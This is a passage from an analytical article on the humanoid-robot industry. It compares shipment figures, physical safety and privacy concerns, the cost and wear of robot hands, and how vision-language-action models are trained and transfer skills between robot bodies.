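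Chinese industry bodies give much higher figures. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites an alliance that counted over 30,000 robots from Chinese makers in the first half of 2026, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another body's count of more than 40,000. The most likely explanation is a looser definition of "humanoid", since including small, cheap robots could easily add thousands.

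China's share also depends on whether a firm counts robots by buyer or by maker. IDC found that Chinese customers received 77.9 percent of the humanoids shipped worldwide (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026). It also found that Chinese makers built 95 percent of the world's humanoids (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026).

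American makers are much smaller. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) gives Omdia's estimates for Figure, Agility and Tesla, which are at most 500 robots each for 2025. Tesla's reported output since August 2026 would put it among the larger manufacturers, but it has kept those robots, so they don't count as deliveries to customers.

#### Checking the 272 percent

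Koetsier and others covering OpenAI's plans have quoted Smart Analytics Global's figure of a 272 percent rise in humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives the totals behind it, about 19,100 robots compared with roughly 5,100 a year earlier. Those totals give a rise of 274.5 percent. Rounding explains the difference, because 5,134 robots in the earlier period would give 272 percent.

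The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is with the first half of 2025. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) wrongly says that shipments nearly quadrupled "in six months". IDC's figures imply about 4,700 robots in the first half of 2025 and 13,300 in the second, so its total of 25,000 for early 2026 was 88 percent higher than the previous six months. Counterpoint's figures imply that shipments roughly doubled over the same period.

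Coverage of OpenAI repeats an annual growth figure of 272 percent, but other firms give higher figures. Counterpoint puts growth at nearly 300 percent and IDC at 432 percent.

Koetsier reports that IDC's average robot price fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. But IDC's figures for the whole of 2025, $440 million in revenue from 18,000 robots, give an average of about $24,400. So the average price rose compared with 2025 as a whole, probably because customers bought a different mix of models.

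#### What buyers do with them

Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. IDC says 69 percent went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and government data centres. Both can be true only if "commercial" includes a lot of entertainment, such as renting out dancing robots.

Counterpoint's breakdown by use puts entertainment, research and data collection together at over 60 percent, reception and guidance at about 19 percent, manufacturing at 13 percent and warehouses at 5 percent. At those shares, manufacturing and warehouses account for around 4,000 of 22,000 robots. INFOX.ru reports that industrial use still consists mainly of pilot projects. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 and that only a few thousand were working, according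 to Nexithon Technologies.

DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) attributes most of the third-quarter increase in shipments to service jobs in shops, theme parks and public places. UBTech's market share rose from 4.4 percent in the first half to 19.8 percent in the third quarter, helped by its new reception robots. XPENG's choice of first job looks better given these figures, but the company will face more competition than it would have a year ago.

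### Why a humanoid cannot simply be switched off

An industrial arm bolted to the floor is easy to make safe. The emergency stop cuts the power, and brakes hold the joints still. A humanoid stopped this way could still fall, because locked joints keep it upright only if its weight is already over its feet, and in the middle of a step it often isn't.

A falling humanoid can badly hurt someone. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled stiffly, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second (√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7)), or 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly. The 30-kilogram NEO would hit a person with about a third of the energy of a 90-kilogram Atlas falling from the same height.

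A safer method is to keep the power on until the robot has put both feet down and knelt or sat. But this needs working motors, sensors and a computer when one of them may have failed. XPENG's backup controller for IRON is one answer to this problem. The method also takes time, and the robot could still hit someone on the way down.

The other way to protect people is to keep them away from the robot, as Agility has done with Digit. But a separate work area takes up floor space and limits the jobs a robot can do. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Launches Digit 5* that the next model should work beside people without safety fences. GXO's new sites will start with the older Digit 4, so they won't test that claim immediately.

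In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, which suits arms that are safe once they stop. That year, a working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. ISO standards commonly take about three years to write, so publication in 2027 or 2028 would be normal. Without the new standard, a maker and its customer have to decide for themselves what is safe enough. The planned standard is also for industrial robots, so it would not set requirements for humanoids in homes.

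#### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleged that Figure dismissed him for warning its leaders that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. According to his complaint, a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash about six millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleged that Figure had weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors.

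Figure replied that it had fired Gruendel for poor performance, called his allegations false and said it would discredit them in court. Neither account is neutral, because Gruendel could gain money from the case and Figure has investors and customers to reassure.

A robot that can lift heavy parts quickly can also injure someone, so the claim about strength is not surprising in itself. It matters more whether Figure limits the robot's speed and force when a person is near, and whether those limits hold when something breaks. The BMW results don't show this, because Figure reported parts and hours but no measurements of impact force. An independent laboratory could measure that force without waiting for the court.

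### Remote operators in homes

If NEO had not learned a chore, 1X's early customers could let a 1X employee control the robot to do it. The employee, a stranger to the household, would see its rooms through the robot's cameras. Unlike a fixed security camera, the robot can also move between rooms and open drawers.

1X announced that owners can choose when an operator may connect, mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people. These protections help, but blurring people does not hide a bank letter or a prescription on the table. Owners also cannot easily consent for their guests, and a child may not understand that someone is watching through the robot.

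Some loss of privacy is hard to avoid with 1X's way of improving NEO. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said the company needs customers' data to make the product better. If remote operation works well, NEO should need it less each year, but this means the first owners give up the most privacy while their robot is least capable. 1X could reduce the problem by paying volunteers or renting ordinary houses for training, although it would then collect data from fewer kinds of home.

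Hackers are a separate risk, even if no company employee ever connects to the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I. advises readers to check a security warning about Unitree's G1 before putting any connected robot on a home network. A hacked humanoid could leak private pictures, as a hacked laptop can, and could also unlock the front door.

### What the sales mean for OpenAI

OpenAI is starting late, but it has not lost the market for general-purpose robot workers, because that market barely exists yet. Most of the robots sold so far went to researchers, entertainers and data collectors. Customers also seem willing to switch makers or use several, as GXO plans to do. UBTech's share more than quadrupled between the first half of the year and the third quarter. A company with a much more capable robot could probably still win buyers in 2028.

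OpenAI's robot will have trouble competing on price. Unitree sells a G1 for $13,500 and makes a profit, so OpenAI's robot would have to do far more to justify a higher price. American policy may protect it from foreign competition at home. TechRepublic reports that new foreign-made robots generally can't get the radio approval they need for sale in the United States, although models with earlier approval can stay on the market. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that China will require export licences for robot joints from 29 December 2026. This gives OpenAI another reason to design its own actuators.

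The sales are weaker evidence about whether OpenAI is right to put intelligence first. Buyers who want a research machine or a dancer do not need a general-purpose AI, so Unitree's profits are little evidence of how valuable such an AI would be. The small number of robots in warehouses and factories is consistent with OpenAI's view that robots lack the necessary AI, but fragile hands, high prices and unresolved safety rules would also keep the number small.

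OpenAI's main disadvantage is its lack of experience running humanoids at work. Figure learned that the forearm was its robot's weak point only after months of factory shifts, and OpenAI can't learn from its table-mounted arms how a walking robot's wrists, knees and batteries wear out together. A demonstration in 2027 would not by itself provide that experience. OpenAI could gain it without a sales force by putting robots to work in its own data centres well before it tries to sell them.

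## Whether intelligence or the body holds humanoids back

Altman considers the design of a robot's body less important than its "brain." Parvez reported this as a claim that the brain is harder to create, which is a slightly different claim. The exact design of the body might matter little if a humanoid can get by with a mediocre one, but even a mediocre body that survives a year of work could be very hard to build.

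Musk thinks both the intelligence and the body are unsolved. According to Lambert, he said on Tesla's October call that the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability were problems to solve before Optimus goes to customers. In October 2025, according to the news site GMT8 Press, he called the hand and forearm the biggest engineering challenge. A year later, by 易's account, Tesla regarded most of the electromechanical design other than the hand and forearm as nearly settled.

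Altman and Musk agree that the AI is unfinished but disagree about the body. If every existing humanoid received a perfect control policy as a software update, many should become useful workers, going by Altman's ranking. If Musk is right, they would be useful only until their hands wore out, which might take a few weeks.

### How a robot hand works

Most of the muscles that curl a person's fingers are in the forearm and pull on the fingers through tendons. 1X copied this arrangement for NEO's new hand, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, and Tesla recently moved its hand motors to the forearm too. The forearm has room for bigger motors, and putting them there keeps the hand light. But the cords that serve as tendons have to cross a wrist that bends, and they stretch, rub and eventually fray. At BMW, the forearm of Figure's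 robot failed more often than any other part, which suggests that the space is hard to use.

Putting the motors in the palm or fingers avoids the long cords. The motors can turn the joints through small gears or push them with rigid rods called linkages. The HX5-D20, a hand with 20 degrees of freedom, uses direct drive instead of cords or linkages. A technician can replace one of its fingers by undoing a few screws, according to its maker's announcement, *New 5-finger, 20 DOF HX5-D20 hand with ROS 2*. That is a sensible way to deal with wear, though motors inside the hand leave less room for other parts.

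It is hard to make a robot finger both slim and strong. Suppose a fingertip 8 centimetres from the knuckle has to press with 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water. The knuckle needs 1.6 newton-metres of torque (20 × 0.08). To supply that, a cord passing one centimetre from the centre of the joint has to pull with 160 newtons, about the weight of 16 kilograms. If a slimmer finger puts the cord half a centimetre from the centre, the pull doubles to 320 newtons, and the cord probably has to be thinner as well.

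Friction adds to the load. When a cord slides around a curve, the motor has to pull *e*^(*μθ*) times as hard as the cord pulls on the finger, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *θ* is the total bend in radians. With *μ* at 0.1 and bends that add up to half a turn, the motor pulls 37 percent harder. The loss changes as the wrist moves and the cord ages, so the motor's current is a poor guide to how hard the fingertip is pressing.

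Gears have a similar problem. Halving a motor's length and diameter cuts its torque to about an eighth or less, so it needs a gear ratio at least eight times as high to deliver the same torque. If the last gear is also half the size but carries the same torque, the force on its teeth doubles while their cross-section falls to a quarter, so the stress on them is eight times as high. This is presumably why Tesla's engineer was still worried about the custom gears in October.

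The fingertips also need touch sensors and a soft covering. A soft layer moulds around an object, which helps the hand hold a smooth cup without crushing it. A thick layer lasts longer than a thin one but loses more detail, because it spreads the pressure sideways before it reaches the sensors, so a sharp edge registers as a broad, blurred area. The sensors' wiring also has to last, even though some of it bends every time a finger does.

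XPENG's latest hand has to fit 375 touch sensors alongside its joints, according to 快科技's *小鹏IRON人形机器人配备1:1灵巧手* (2026). Air channels and a temperature control keep its surface between 25 and 40 degrees Celsius so that it is comfortable to hold. 智东西's *小鹏最新人形机器人来了！今年研发花了30亿，明年1月量产* (2026) reports that IRON detects pressure, friction and slipping, and adjusts its grip accordingly. XPENG showed the hand working a Rubik's cube in November and says it can pick up crisps and eggs. These tasks are good tests of touch and control, but they need little force and cause little wear.

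### What a worn-out hand costs

In November 2025, He Xiaopeng said that XPENG's tests had shown rapid wear when humanoids did factory jobs such as tightening screws, according to GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025). He added that a robot hand cost as much as employing a worker for several years.

The wear is easy to believe. A robot that grips something every ten seconds for ten hours a day closes its hand 3,600 times a day. That adds up to 90,000 times in a month of 25 working days, and more than a million times in a year.

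He Xiaopeng's cost figure seems a little high. 虎嗅网 estimates that a humanoid costs 400,000 to 600,000 yuan to build when the maker produces fewer than 1,000 a year, and that the hands account for about 25 percent of the hardware cost. If that share covers both hands, a pair costs 100,000 to 150,000 yuan. China's statistics bureau put the average income of a migrant worker at just under 5,000 yuan a month in 2024, or about 60,000 a year. A pair of hands would therefore cost 1.7 to 2.5 years' wages, and a single hand about one year's. He Xiaopeng may have meant a pair, or an expensive prototype.

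Other estimates are lower. Huajin Securities puts the hands at about 17 percent of a humanoid's cost, as cited in Gasgoo's *Can a 500-Yuan Dexterous Hand Grasp the Industry's Lifeline?* The table gives the time a pair must last before replacing it costs no more than one worker's wages:

| Price of a pair | Basis | Break-even life at 5,000 yuan a month |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 yuan | 25% of a 600,000-yuan robot | 30 months |
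| 100,000 yuan | 25% of a 400,000-yuan robot | 20 months |
| 68,000 yuan | 17% of a 400,000-yuan robot | 14 months |
| 37,500 yuan | 25% of the 150,000-yuan cost implied by He Xiaopeng's price and margin | 7.5 months |
| 1,000 yuan | Two hands at the price in Gasgoo's headline | 6 days |

If the 100,000-yuan pair of hands lasted only one month, it would cost twenty times the worker's wages, not counting the rest of the robot. Running the robot for two shifts would not help much, because its hands would wear out twice as fast.

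Cheap hands might help as much as durable ones. Replacing two 500-yuan hands every month would cost a fifth of the wage, so a factory could treat them as disposable. It is unclear whether a hand at that price could do the job. FedEx's *From Demo To Deployment*, a promotional article about the Chinese hand maker LinkerBot, puts the most advanced hands at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The calculation also differs in America, where wages are higher. If an early Optimus cost $50,000 to build and its hands made up 17 percent of that, a pair would cost $8,500, or about two months' pay for a worker earning $25 an hour. (The build cost and wage are illustrative.) Tesla could therefore make money with hands that would be uneconomic in a Chinese factory. This may be partly why Tesla wants to start with industrial work and XPENG with reception.

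### Gears, screws and magnets

A company that has designed a good hand still needs the parts to build it. Musk said in October that Optimus output would depend on the weakest link in its supply chain, according to 易.

The weak points in XPENG's hardware are mostly in the hands. 虎嗅网 reports that 85 percent of IRON's supply chain overlaps with that of XPENG's cars, including motors, batteries and cooling. The other 15 percent includes the hands, the miniature joints, the wiring in the fingers and wrists, and the soft skin. Makers have no experience with these parts from building cars, and people still do much of the assembly. Across the industry, only 60 to 75 percent of humanoids in small production runs pass inspection the first time, compared with more than 95 percent of cars on an established line.

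Finger motors depend on strong magnets, because a weaker magnet produces less torque in the same small space. China produces over 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. In April 2025, Musk said that China's new export licences for magnets had affected Optimus.

China's position in precision gears and screws is newer. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems long dominated the harmonic gears used in robot joints, and European firms made many of the best roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push in legs and some hands. Chinese suppliers have been taking business from both. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, expects that better robots could help the country replace more of the components and machine tools it still imports.

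China may already be well ahead in finished robot hands. FedEx says LinkerBot alone has more than 80 percent of the world market for hands with many degrees of freedom, though this is probably LinkerBot's own figure.

For some Chinese makers, a robot's intelligence is harder to obtain than its body. Fortune (2026) reports that the United States is ahead, by some measures, in AI for robots. MERICS finds that Chinese humanoid firms still rely on others' "physical AI stack", which presumably means mainly American chips and software. So the body is likely to be a bigger obstacle for OpenAI than for AgiBot, even though it is Altman who ranks the body second.

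### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, thinks companies are training their robots on the wrong data. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, starts with the successes of machine learning in speech, images and language. He argues that in each case engineers first worked out how to present the data. They split sound into bands of frequencies before a network learned to transcribe it, built image networks that recognise a cat wherever it appears in the picture, and cut text into short, reusable pieces.

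Nobody has done the equivalent for touch. People have recorded and transmitted sound and pictures for over a century, but there is no standard way to capture what a fingertip feels and play it back. Brooks criticises Figure and Tesla in particular for relying on video of people's hands, which doesn't record force. He also doubts that a robot's control policy should map the latest sensor readings directly to the next movement. People seem to follow a plan with their hands and use touch to adjust it.

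His most vivid evidence comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, where a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. XPENG's hand has 375 sensors, or about one for every 45 receptors in a human hand.

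But the woman with numb fingertips did light the match. She could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and she used her eyes and a lifetime of practice to make up for the numbness. The experiment is good evidence that touch makes skilled work much faster. It is also some evidence for Altman's view, since a capable brain compensated for a badly impaired hand.

Brooks has a commercial interest in the question because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money. He is also deliberately contrarian. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* quotes him as saying he likes to find what everyone else assumes "and negate that thing". This approach served him well in the 1980s, when he noticed that insects with tiny brains moved better than his robots.

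Robot-learning researchers have two replies to Brooks, although neither was written in response to him. The first is to collect the missing data. *RAPID Hand* presents a low-cost hand with 20 degrees of freedom and the equipment an operator uses to control it. The hand records fingertip touch, joint positions and the view from a wrist camera, synchronised with a delay of under 7 milliseconds. The short delay matters when something slips, because a falling object drops about a quarter of a millimetre in 7 milliseconds but more than 5 millimetres in the 33 milliseconds between frames of an ordinary video. Brooks praises a similar project at MIT, in which a person wears a robot hand mounted parallel to their own and feels some of the force on its joints.

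The second reply is that touch may be less necessary than Brooks thinks. OpenAI's Dactyl policy controlled a robot hand that turned a block in its fingers without touch sensors, relying on the positions of the block and the fingertips. This is a counterexample, but the task was fairly forgiving, since a policy can recover from pressing a block slightly too hard, whereas a match would snap.

Brooks's argument is more convincing about video than about learning in general. Since he wrote the essay, XPENG has presented a hand that responds to slipping, and Tesla has planned large-scale practice on real robots, which can record forces if their hands have the right sensors. In February 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Brooks still considered humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking". His claim about hardware has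 held up better than his claim about data. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial use, and Musk and He Xiaopeng have more or less agreed.

### The same body under different control

Good evidence also supports Altman's view. 易 points out that humanoids can already run, jump and fight, but their value depends on whether they can plan from an instruction and cope when things change. A reporter for 虎嗅网 who visited several factories over two years found robots only loading machines and inspecting products. Tesla's own factory robots were still running programs for specific tasks in September.

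Running and fighting show that a robot has good leg motors and balance control, but they show very little about its hands, because boxing doesn't require working fingers. Even with perfect AI, a robot with a two-jaw gripper would not be a good electrician. Many of the humanoids on sale probably lack hands suited to fine work. If LinkerBot's output of just over 1,000 hands a month was 80 percent of the market, the whole market was about 1,250 hands a month, enough for some 600 robots. Counterpoint counted around 3,700 humanoids shipped per month in the first half of 2026. The two figures may cover different dates, and some makers build their own hands, so the comparison is rough.

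A fairer test is to keep the same body and change what controls it. NEO, for example, does more when one of 1X's remote operators controls it than on its own. When an operator succeeds at a task that NEO's own software cannot do, the motors and fingers were evidently good enough for that attempt, so the shortfall must be in the control, as Altman would predict.

An operator's success shows that the robot's body can do a task, but a failure may only reflect the limits of remote control. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, notes that operators usually get no force feedback at the wrist, can do little more with the fingers than open and close them, and have no sense of touch. He guesses from videos that they work to within one to three centimetres. A robot that drops a plate under those conditions might have done better with a policy that could use its sensors directly.

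Operators can also hide faults in the body. A person soon learns to compensate for a loose finger joint, perhaps without noticing, while engineers might have to retrain a policy to handle it. Short trials also don't measure wear, which breaks a finger after roughly the same number of grips whoever controls it. NEO was slow at loading a dishwasher even when a person controlled it.

XPENG has found it difficult to improve a robot's control and body separately, though the comparison also assumes that engineers can do this. According to 虎嗅网, He Xiaopeng told reporters that a small change to the field of view of IRON's head camera affected the settings for shaking hands, bending at the waist and every hand movement. He wants his engineers to develop the hand's touch sensors, joints, control software and vision-language-action model together. This is close to Adcock's reason for leaving OpenAI,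 and it suggests that a company could lose a lot of time by finishing either the body or the control first.

### Why long tasks fail

Even a policy that rarely makes mistakes will often fail at a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the robot cannot recover from a failure, it finishes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 percent per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 60 percent of the time.

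| Success per step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Real robots' success rates on single tasks are in about this range. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, has been testing a humanoid that loads nuts at a station in its car factory. The humanoid's success rate rose from 90.2 to 98 percent in four months, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The success rate was 90 percent on two newer jobs, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding parts bins.

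Xiaomi says the robot is now only one percentage point behind human workers at loading nuts. That is impressive, but the robot still fails twice as often as they do, 2 percent of the time compared with 1 percent. At one nut a minute, it would fail about ten times in an eight-hour shift. If a person needs five minutes to deal with each failure, that adds up to about 50 minutes of work per shift.

Robots can finish long tasks more often if they notice their mistakes and try again. Suppose the robot with 99 percent success per step notices nine out of ten of its mistakes and gets one more try at each. Its effective success rate per step rises to about 99.9 percent, and it finishes the 50 steps nearly 95 percent of the time instead of 61 percent, without more precise hands. Noticing that a plug is crooked and trying again is mostly a job for the AI, helped by touch, so this arithmetic supports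 Altman's view for long, varied tasks.

But retrying only helps if the robot can undo its mistake. It can pick up a dropped towel, but it can't repair a broken egg. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which isn't true when hardware is worn. Once a finger's cord has stretched, the robot may miss the same grip on every retry.

### Which jobs each problem limits

Whether intelligence or the body is the main obstacle depends on how much a job varies and how hard it is on the hands. Guiding visitors requires conversation and safe walking but hardly any grip. Musk said in October 2025 that Optimus was already showing visitors around Tesla's engineering headquarters 24 hours a day, so for that job the hands and the AI seem to matter less than whether anyone will pay for it.

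Moving boxes is also within reach, since simple grippers can do it and the boxes vary little. A car-parts supplier in Sichuan agreed in 2025 to buy nearly 100 of AgiBot's wheeled A2-W robots for this work, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). The deal was worth tens of millions of yuan, so each robot cost at least 200,000 yuan. The limits on this work are price, speed and hours between breakdowns, which are mostly problems of the body.

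For repetitive assembly, such as tightening screws, the hand is clearly a bigger problem than intelligence. The job hardly changes, so the robot needs little general intelligence, but closing its fingers tens of thousands of times a month wears down the hand. A better model could reduce the wear by making the robot grip more gently, though probably not twentyfold. In many cases, factories could use a fixed arm with a powered screwdriver instead, which is cheaper because it doesn't need fingers.

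In housework, by contrast, intelligence is the main limit, followed closely by touch when objects are slippery, fragile or out of sight. Each grip is usually light and the robot makes fewer of them, but the objects, rooms and instructions keep changing. Operators controlling today's robots can complete, slowly, at least some chores that the robots' own policies cannot. Holson's fifteen test tasks include hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, and a stronger motor would not help much with either.

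OpenAI's first job, work in data centres, is somewhere in between, because plugging in cables needs good hands as well as a good policy. But a technician might handle only 200 cables and parts in a day, compared with 3,600 parts on an assembly line. If wear depends mainly on the number of grips, a hand that lasts a month on the assembly line would last about 450 working days in a data centre. Durability is therefore a less urgent problem for Altman than for Musk, at least until OpenAI tries to sell its robots to factories.

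## Where training data comes from and whether a lab must own its robots

A better policy would help humanoids most with long, varied jobs, and OpenAI is very good at training large models. But no collection of recorded movements is yet comparable in size to the text its language models learned from. A large language model learns from roughly ten trillion words, which would take one person about 670 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. Generalist, a start-up that trains robot models, says it has the world's largest collection of recorded physical work, which came to a little over 500,000 hours in April 2026.

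Text is also easier to learn from. A language model has to predict the next word, which the text already contains. A video of someone tying a shoelace shows roughly where the fingers go, but it doesn't contain the joint angles or motor commands that a robot's policy has to output, so somebody has to record or estimate them.

### What each source of data costs and lacks

| Source | Main cost | Best feature | What it lacks |
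|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and a paid operator for every hour | Correct movements for that exact robot | Speed, touch and variety |
| Recordings of people | Cameras or wearable devices | Fast, skilled work in many places | The robot's own body and, usually, force |
| Simulation | Building the scenes, after which extra hours are nearly free | Huge numbers of attempts | Accurate friction, cloth and cables |
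| Robots practising alone | Robots, repairs and resetting objects | Experience of the robot's own mistakes | Examples of the right movement |

Teleoperation takes many hours per task. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes 338 hours of recordings for taking Lego apart and another 400 for folding towels. At an illustrative $30 an hour for wages and equipment, the two tasks would cost about $22,000. A thousand tasks at the same average would take 369,000 hours and cost about $11 million, which OpenAI or Tesla could easily afford. It would be harder to think of a thousand useful tasks and move the robots into enough different rooms.

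OpenAI's lab, with about 100 data collectors, might record 100,000 hours a year if each person produces 1,000 usable hours. Generalist was already adding that much every ten weeks in November 2025, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Generalist collects data faster because it mostly puts cheap devices on people instead of giving them robots to operate. It also argues that teleoperation produces slow, hesitant movements because operators cannot feel what the robot touches and must cope with delays and poor views. The company has an interest in saying so, but Holson made a similar complaint about the lack of touch.

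Developers also use simulation for testing. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind, says that over 90 percent of the test runs during the model's development took place in a simulator. Simulated tests ranked versions of the model in nearly the same order as tests on real robots did. The ranking can hold even when the simulator gets friction wrong, provided the error affects all the versions about equally.

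Of the four sources, practice is the newest at large scale. Tesla plans to use its Academy for this. Unitree is developing an AI system meant to let its humanoids improve without help from engineers, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*.

### How a language model becomes a robot model

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a network that can already interpret pictures and text. Engineers then train it further on robot recordings. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that supplies robot models but not robots, describes the process in detail in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The company began with Google's Gemma 3, a model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and added an "action expert", a smaller network of 860 million parameters that produces the movements.

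Each training example combines what the robot's cameras and joint sensors recorded (*o*), the instruction and other context (*C*), and the movements that followed (*a*). Training adjusts the model, π, to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

log π(*a* | *o*, *C*)

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded movements. A language model trains in much the same way, but it predicts the next word instead of movements.

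Movements need extra care because there is often more than one good answer. If half the operators pick up a mug by the handle and half by the rim, a model that averages them will close its gripper somewhere in between and miss. The action expert avoids this through a method called flow matching. During training, engineers blend a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ω*:

*a*τ = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*, with *τ* between 0 and 1

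The action expert learns which direction leads from the noise towards the movement. When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise and takes five steps in the directions it has learned. Different starting noise may lead to the handle or the rim, but rarely to the gap between them.

The model plans 50 time steps at once, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of those steps before it gets a new plan. During training, the action expert's errors aren't used to adjust the larger network, which helps preserve what Gemma learned from the web.

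OpenAI's lead could carry over at the start of this process, because its models are far better than a four-billion-parameter Gemma. It would have to shrink one, since a robot cannot wait long for its next second of movement. How much this lead helps depends on how much of a robot's skill comes from the starting model rather than the robot data.

### What web knowledge adds in an unfamiliar home

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier Physical Intelligence model in three real homes that were not in its training data. Wheeled robots with two arms and two-jaw grippers put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The team ran ten trials per task and scored the share of steps the robots completed. The robots succeeded fairly consistently at these tasks, which often took two to five minutes.

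The model had trained on only about 400 hours of recordings from such robots, in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other sources, including fixed arms, laboratory robots and captioned pictures from the web.

The team then removed one source of training data at a time. Without the data from other kinds of robot, the model was much worse at household tasks. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to those tasks overall, but the robot became worse at picking out kinds of object it had never trained on and at choosing the next step. That makes sense, because captioned pictures can teach a model what a colander looks like but not how to grip one.

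Black and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4 as the planner, giving it a description of the task and a list of common steps to choose from. It did worse than every other method they tested, including using no separate planner. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and had no training on robot data, so this is weak evidence about what GPT-6 could do. But GPT-4's general ability evidently did not make up for its lack of relevant examples. Recordings of people talking the robot through a chore improved the results a lot, though they made up only about 11 percent of the planning examples from mobile robots.

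The robot still struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles, and its own arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. At times it opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. A stronger general model would probably help with the repeated opening and closing, and perhaps with remembering the spill, but less with unfamiliar handles.

### Moving a skill to a different body

A lab would have less need for its own robots if skills transferred easily between robot bodies. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to fold laundry using recordings from small, light arms, then tested it on folding a shirt with a pair of much heavier industrial arms, for which they had no laundry recordings. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for ten experienced operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. The operators would presumably have improved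 with practice, so the model is probably not as good as an operator trained on those arms. But it did adapt to them by gripping the cloth from straight above, while operators of the small arms often tilted the gripper.

A separate model, which began as an image generator trained on web data, helped by generating pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The pictures improved the folding, and the robot needed them to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on moving it from the fridge to the microwave. This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's strengths could carry over to robotics, since it has also built image generators.

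π0.7 often succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at familiar tasks, but only 60 to 80 percent of the time at new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. At those rates, a job made up of five new tasks would succeed between 8 and 33 percent of the time without retries. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't always tell which tasks are new, because such a large dataset may contain something similar.

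Spoken instructions can partly replace new recordings. A person talked the robot through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, one step at a time, and the team used such instructions to train a planner. The robot could then do the task alone about as well as it had with coaching. OpenAI should be good at this kind of teaching, which depends on following language and needs no new movement data.

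Humanoids are harder to train on other robots' data. Google DeepMind used one model to control a pair of tabletop arms called ALOHA, two larger Franka arms and Apptronik's Apollo humanoid, and tested it on a benchmark of 230 tasks. Apollo gained the most from the other robots' recordings because it had the fewest of its own. But DeepMind's method for aligning the robots' movements helped Apollo less than the arms, perhaps because its body is too different. The model also did better at long tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour, when it wrote out its reasoning before moving. OpenAI has a lot of experience with models that write out their reasoning.

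Working with a human-like hand is harder still. *Gemini Robotics 2*, an account by the software vendor eesel AI of DeepMind's results for its 2026 model, gives a success rate of 89.6 percent for precise insertion with a two-finger gripper and 40 percent for handling a ziplock bag with a human-like hand. The tasks also differ, so the hands alone may not explain the gap, but DeepMind itself wrote that work with several fingers "remains challenging".

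*Motus2* (2026) provides a better-controlled test, with five tasks that include screwing in a light bulb and attaching an eraser. Each model received the same final training on the target robot and had 20 attempts per task:

| Starting point | Average success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0% |
| A general video model | 0% |
| The video model plus first-person recordings of people | 51% |
| The same, plus further training on robot data | 84% |

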